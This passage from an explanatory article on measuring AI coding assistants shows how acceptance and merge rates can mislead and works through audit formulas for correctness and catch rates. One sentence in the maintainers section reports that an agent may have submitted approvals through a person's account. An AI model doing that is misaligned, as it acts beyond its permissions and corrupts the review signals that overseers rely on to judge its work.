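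Cursor also has a language model read users' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. Heule and Katz treat a pasted error message as a reliable sign of failure, and a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success. The error message is more convincing evidence, because a developer who has overlooked a bug will also move on to the next feature.

A randomised comparison solves a different problem. If the sample is large enough, it gives each assistant similar users and tasks. Such a test can save money. Heule and Katz dropped a more expensive model for summarising long conversations after finding that it made a negligible difference to the agent's quality.

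Even in a randomised test, the company would be measuring acceptance, and the rates would still be 72% for X and 81% for Y. With about 350 independent outputs from each assistant, it would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would then choose Y, the worse assistant, and a larger test would make it more confident in that choice.

The company could measure a better outcome, such as whether the code passes tests that the assistant has not seen. Cursor uses CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' sessions, for this purpose, alongside data from real users. Such tests estimate q directly for the chosen tasks, but they miss any mistake they don't check for. They also don't measure h or f, because no developer decides whether to accept the output.

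### Maintainers' decisions

A maintainer's decision to merge a pull request may be better evidence of quality than a developer's decision to accept an assistant's suggestion. Maintainers know the project, usually see test results, and are responsible for the code after merging it. They also judge a finished change, whereas a developer may accept a suggestion just to try it out.

Merging is a form of acceptance, so the same formula applies, with h and f now describing the maintainers. Pinna and colleagues warn that merged pull requests may contain bugs. They found that the merge rate for Devin's pull requests rose by about 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 active weeks. Like reviewers' rising approval rates, this increase could reflect better code or less careful checking. An agent may also have submitted some of the approvals through a person's account.

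A rejection doesn't always mean the code was wrong, either. A maintainer might close a correct pull request because somebody else has already fixed the bug or because the project doesn't want the feature. A company could avoid this ambiguity by asking maintainers a narrower question, such as whether the code does what the task required, without telling them which assistant wrote it. The review would be an audit if maintainers also judged code that developers had rejected.

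### Auditing accepted and rejected output

An audit can recover all three quantities in the formula. Let e be the share of accepted outputs that auditors find to be wrong, and r the share of rejected outputs that they find to be right. Then:

- q = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)r
- h = A(1 − e) ÷ q
- f = Ae ÷ (1 − q)

For assistant X, the log gives A = 72%. Auditors find that 12.5% of a random sample of accepted outputs are wrong and that 25% of a random sample of rejected outputs are right:

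- q = 0.72 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70
- h = 0.63 ÷ 0.70 = 0.90
- f = 0.72 × 0.125 ÷ 0.30 = 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30

These are the values used to construct the example. For Y, auditors would find that about 30% of accepted outputs are wrong and 16% of rejected ones are right, which gives a q of 60%. The company would then see that X is right more often than Y and that developers catch more of X's mistakes.

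The samples do not need to be very large. If auditors check 200 accepted and 200 rejected outputs from X, the 95% confidence intervals are about 66% to 74% for q and 22% to 38% for f. Auditing both assistants this way would give the company roughly an 85% chance of detecting that X is right more often. At 10 minutes per output, the 800 judgements would take about 133 hours.

The audit corrects the acceptance rate only if the auditors are better than the developers at finding mistakes. Suppose they find all of X's mistakes but miss half of the wrong outputs that developers accepted from Y. They would count 12 of Y's wrong outputs as right and estimate its q at 72%, slightly above X's 70%. The company would again choose Y, because the auditors, like the developers, had missed subtle mistakes. Planting known errors in the audit sample would show how many the auditors miss, at least for errors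 of that kind.

Auditing also can't correct for differences in users and tasks, so a company comparing two assistants needs to randomise as well. If an assistant filters its suggestions, the company should let a small random share of the blocked ones through and audit those too, or it won't know what the filter removes. Similarly, de Moor and colleagues have to turn off their old filter while collecting data to train a new one, because otherwise they would see users' reactions only to suggestions the old filter allowed.

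Finally, q counts every mistake equally, whether it is a misleading comment in the discount function or a formula that charges customers the wrong price. If most of X's 9 accepted mistakes affected prices and most of Y's 24 affected only comments, a shop might reasonably prefer Y. Auditors could record how serious each mistake is, but the company would still have to decide how many misleading comments are as bad as one wrong price.
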